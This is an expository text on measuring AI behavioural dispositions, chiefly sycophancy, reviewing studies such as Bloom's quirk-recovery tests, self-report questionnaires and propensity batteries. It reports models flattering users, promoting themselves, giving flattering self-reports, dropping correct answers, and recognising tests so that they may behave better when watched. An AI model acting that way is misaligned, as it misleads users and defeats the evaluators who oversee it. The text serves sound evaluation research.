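An estimate can be tested on scenarios that differ more and more from those used to make it. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this for beliefs in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, and their approach would also suit dispositions. In each of three domains, including medical screening, they asked language models for 16 different answers about each of 500 cases. They used some of a model's answers to infer how likely it thought an event was, then predicted its other answers. Next they made predictions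 for a way of posing the decision that their statistical model had not been fitted to, for a new domain, and for both at once. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable language models but became much worse for weaker ones.

Researchers could test an estimate of flattery in the same steps, going from new poems to new wording to business plans. Success would show that one quantity explains the ratings in all these settings, but that quantity could still be wordiness rather than flattery.

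The prediction must also be more accurate than one made without data on the model being studied. Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict in which situations each of 12 models would behave worse. Using the average behaviour of the other models as the prediction gave a mean correlation of 0.53 across nine evaluations, and 0.67 for sycophancy, because models tend to be sycophantic on the same subjects. An estimate that reaches a correlation of 0.5 may therefore contain no information specific to the model.

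They also had a language model write new scenarios resembling the original ones. Behaviour in the new scenarios correlated with behaviour in the originals at only 0.14 on average, and at 0.29 for sycophancy. This result concerns which situations produce worse behaviour, not a model's overall rate, but it is still a reason to check invented scenarios against real conversations.

### Recovering a known behaviour

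Anchors provide known answers for single replies. A researcher can create a similar check for a whole model by instructing it to behave in a certain way and seeing whether the test detects the change. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) used this check on a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025. The person using the tool describes a behaviour, and language models then write scenarios, play the user in each conversation and score the result from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or higher.

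The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 standing instructions (a system prompt) describing one of ten quirks, such as flattery, defending inanimate objects or becoming ever more peppy. They ran 50 conversations with each quirky version and 50 with the same model without the instructions, and repeated this three times. Neither the model conducting the conversation nor the judge saw the instructions. For nine of the ten quirks, the scores clearly separated the two versions.

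On the tenth behaviour, self-promotion, the ordinary model scored about as high as the model told to promote itself. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that the ordinary model really did promote itself that much, and that the score wasn't caused by the judge rating everything as self-promotion. A recovery test therefore needs a baseline that mostly lacks the behaviour.

A successful separation doesn't establish the ordinary model's rate either. Flattery was one of the nine successes, yet Bloom's report on the ordinary model also found significant flattery. A model told to flatter may also do so more blatantly than one that learned to in training, so a judge that detects instructed flattery could still miss the trained kind.

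Instructing a model to show the same behaviour at several strengths is a harder test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed 12 models to show each of four propensities at seven levels, from −3 to +3. The instructed and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. The failures are ambiguous. For example, one model's correlation on introversion was only 0.12, either because the model ignored the instructions or because the test couldn't detect their effect.

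### What else moved Bloom's results

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared these labels with the scores of several judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to establish that Opus judges a particular one, such as flattery, well. The researchers had also refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

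The researchers then had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude judges, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly on self-preservation. They made each request slightly different to prevent caching, so the Claude judges' consistency did not come from cached responses.

The results also depended on which model played the user. Four models each played the user in the same scenarios, with Opus 4.1 always as the judge. On growing peppiness, the quirky and ordinary versions differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user and by about 6 points with the others. Researchers who use only one model as the user can't separate its influence from the disposition of the model under test.

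Bloom's rankings were more stable than its rates, but they still varied. In rankings of four Claude models by their tendency to favour themselves, agreement (Kendall's *W*) was 0.66 across different numbers of example transcripts and 0.38 across different amounts of reasoning by the evaluating model. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in nearly every version of the evaluation, while the order of the other three varied.

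Newer Claude models also often recognised that they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices this, an estimate of its dispositions could pass any of the four tests and still not hold in ordinary use.

### A model's report on itself

A model's answer about whether it flatters users is one more rating to check for bias. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, compared 25 models' answers to psychological questionnaires with the advice they gave. The researchers turned 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 scenarios, each with one action that expressed a trait and one that opposed it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. People unanimously preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking.

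The researchers compared the models' self-reports with their behaviour only on scenarios where people disagreed, because following a clear social norm reveals little about a trait. All 25 models rated their own impulsiveness below the midpoint of a seven-point scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

The two midpoints aren't really comparable, since the share of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the scenarios make it. The comparisons between models are better evidence. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it. Even for a single model, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with less of the matching behaviour.

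The models also had to choose one action and answer in at most two sentences, because otherwise most of them hedged. The results therefore describe the advice a model gives when a user insists on a clear answer.

Contreras ruled out one possible explanation for the mismatch, that psychological questionnaires were written for people, by writing 300 new questions about things AI models do, such as refusing harmless requests. Each model answered every question 30 times and gave very stable answers, but the average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was only 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, and its interval included zero.

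On responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, self-reports correlated with judges' ratings at 0.53 and with people's ratings at 0.18. With 25 models, this difference is only suggestive. It could arise if judges and self-reports both reflect the same idea of a good assistant. In that case, their agreement would reflect a shared error and would not confirm that either is accurate.

Self-reports also tend to be flattering. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would behave harmfully, the models gave answers about 15 percentage points lower than when asked about capable AI agents in general. The self-reports correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.04, and the answers about AI in general at 0.16. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned correct answers after predicting that it would never do so in any subject.

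#### Replacing self-report with observers

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) had GPT-4o play 100 characters with assigned personalities. For each character, GPT-4o also played 15 observers, who were relatives, friends and colleagues. After five conversations with the character, each observer filled in a personality questionnaire about it.

The characters' self-reports correlated with their assigned traits at 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.55 to 0.86 for the observers' average. The instructions were still in the prompt when the characters answered the questionnaire, so the higher correlations aren't evidence that self-report is better. One character, told to be extremely disagreeable, rated its own agreeableness at 1.7 out of 5. The observers rated it 3.0, and in the published dialogue it is unhelpful but fairly polite. A recovery test should therefore measure what a model does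 and keep its instructions away from the rater, as Bloom did.

Human ratings correlated better with the observers' ratings than with the characters' self-ratings on three of five traits, and slightly worse on the other two. This comparison used only 16 sets of human ratings.

Adding observers beyond five to seven helped little. On agreeableness, observers scored characters 0.91 points higher than the characters scored themselves, a gap that more observers wouldn't remove. All the observers were the same language model, so the gains may have levelled off early because the observers shared errors, rather than because seven were enough to capture all the available information.

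### Scenarios graded by strength

A list of scenarios is more informative if some detect only extreme tendencies and others detect mild ones. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 8,376 such scenarios for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and agreeableness. Each scenario has an appropriate action, a biased action and a third that is wrong for another reason. Each also has a band on a scale from −3 to +3 that marks the levels of the propensity that still lead to the appropriate action.

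Flattery isn't among the 28, but it could have a similar scale, from needlessly harsh at −3 to fawning at +3. If a user wants honest comments on a limerick for an office party, little is at stake, and even a mild flatterer at +1 might overpraise it, so the band would end at 0. If a pilot asks about a checklist with a dangerous gap, only an extreme flatterer at +3 would approve it, so the band would end at +2. A model that overpraises the limerick but doesn't approve the checklist would be at +1 or +2.

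The method of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues turns such results into an estimate. If θ is the model's level, the probability of the appropriate action is proportional to

σ(*a*(θ − lower end)) × σ(*a*(upper end − θ))

where σ is the logistic function and *a* sets how sharply the probability falls at the ends of the band. The method rescales the product so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band and is close to 0.5 at its ends. For a band from −3 to +1 and a basic slope of 1, a model at 0 acts appropriately about 90% of the time, a model at +1 54% and a model at +2 17%. The estimate is the level that makes the observed choices most probable.

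The bands need checking too. GPT-4o wrote the battery's scenarios with an intended band for each, and GPT-5.1 assigned its own bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands were identical for 30.5% of scenarios and within one level at both ends for 83.2%. For scenarios meant to catch the mildest biases, fewer than 9% matched exactly, because GPT-5.1 tended to predict that a mildly biased model would still pass. Both models used the same scoring guide, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the bands were right. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth, and they don't estimate the propensities of any AI model.

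### Telling a varying disposition from an unstable estimate

If a model flatters in one scenario and not in another, the situation may have caused the difference, or chance may have. Running each scenario several times helps to separate the two. Suppose that two models each answer four prompts ten times, and that these are the numbers of flattering replies:

| Scenario | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
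| Weak poem | 9 | 6 |
| Business plan | 8 | 3 |
| Chemistry question | 0 | 5 |
| Computer code | 1 | 4 |
| **Overall rate** | **45%** | **45%** |

Even if the scenario had no effect, the four rates would differ somewhat by chance. With *k* runs per scenario and an observed rate *p* in each, the variance expected from chance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), divided by *k* − 1. For Model B this is 0.026, and the observed variance between the four rates is 0.017, so the apparent gap between poems and business plans is no larger than chance would produce. For Model A the observed variance is 0.217 and the variance expected from chance is only 0.009, so the scenario clearly matters.

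Model B is erratic, but after 40 runs the estimate of its overall rate has a typical error of about 8 points, and more runs will reduce that error. If the four prompts are a random sample of all the situations of interest, the estimate of Model A's overall rate has a typical error of about 23 points, and only more scenarios will reduce it much. Reporting Model A's rate separately for each kind of situation is also more useful than reporting an overall rate.

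When Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each, scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages. Some of this needn't indicate a fault in the test, since the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest when its probability *p* is one half. But Bloom's simulated user also adapts to the model's replies, so repeated runs of a scenario aren't identical. Fixed prompts with a single reply remove that source of variation, leaving only the model's own variation and the judge's noise.

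Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models answering the same dilemma 20 times typically chose the same action more than 90% of the time, even where people were evenly divided. For models this consistent, an evaluator learns more from testing a new scenario than from repeating an old one.

### Writing the statement

Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite Bloom's results together with the full configuration that produced them, including the description of the behaviour and the models used. Studies with human raters need the same detail. Here is an adequate statement for an invented assistant:

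> Assistant X, version 2.1, used without a system prompt, flattered users in an estimated 20% of replies (95% interval 13–27%), meaning that it praised their work more than the work deserved. The rate was 41% for feedback on creative work (two fifths of the scenarios) and 6% for factual questions (the rest). The study used 200 real user prompts from October 2026, with five replies to each. Ninety US adults, weighted to match the assistant's users by age, gave three ratings per reply without knowing which assistant wrote it. Differences between raters accounted for 25% of the variance in single ratings. The estimate assumes that in ordinary use raters catch 85% of flattering replies and wrongly flag 5% of others, as they did with anchors. If raters all overlook smoother flattery and catch only 60%, the rate is 29%.

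The last sentence matters because the interval covers sampling error and uncertainty about the anchors, but not the possibility that the anchors were easier than ordinary replies. A poor statement could come from the same data:

> In 3,000 ratings, Assistant X gave honest, unflattering replies 79% of the time. Raters agreed with each other 87% of the time, which confirms that the assistant rarely flatters.

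The 79% is the uncorrected share of ratings that didn't report flattery, and it doesn't measure honesty. The 3,000 ratings cover only 200 prompts, which limits how much evidence they provide. Raters who flagged 21% of replies at random would agree 67% of the time, and raters who all missed the same flattery would agree even more often. A novelist who read this statement would expect candid feedback, but the assistant flatters in about two of every five replies about creative work.
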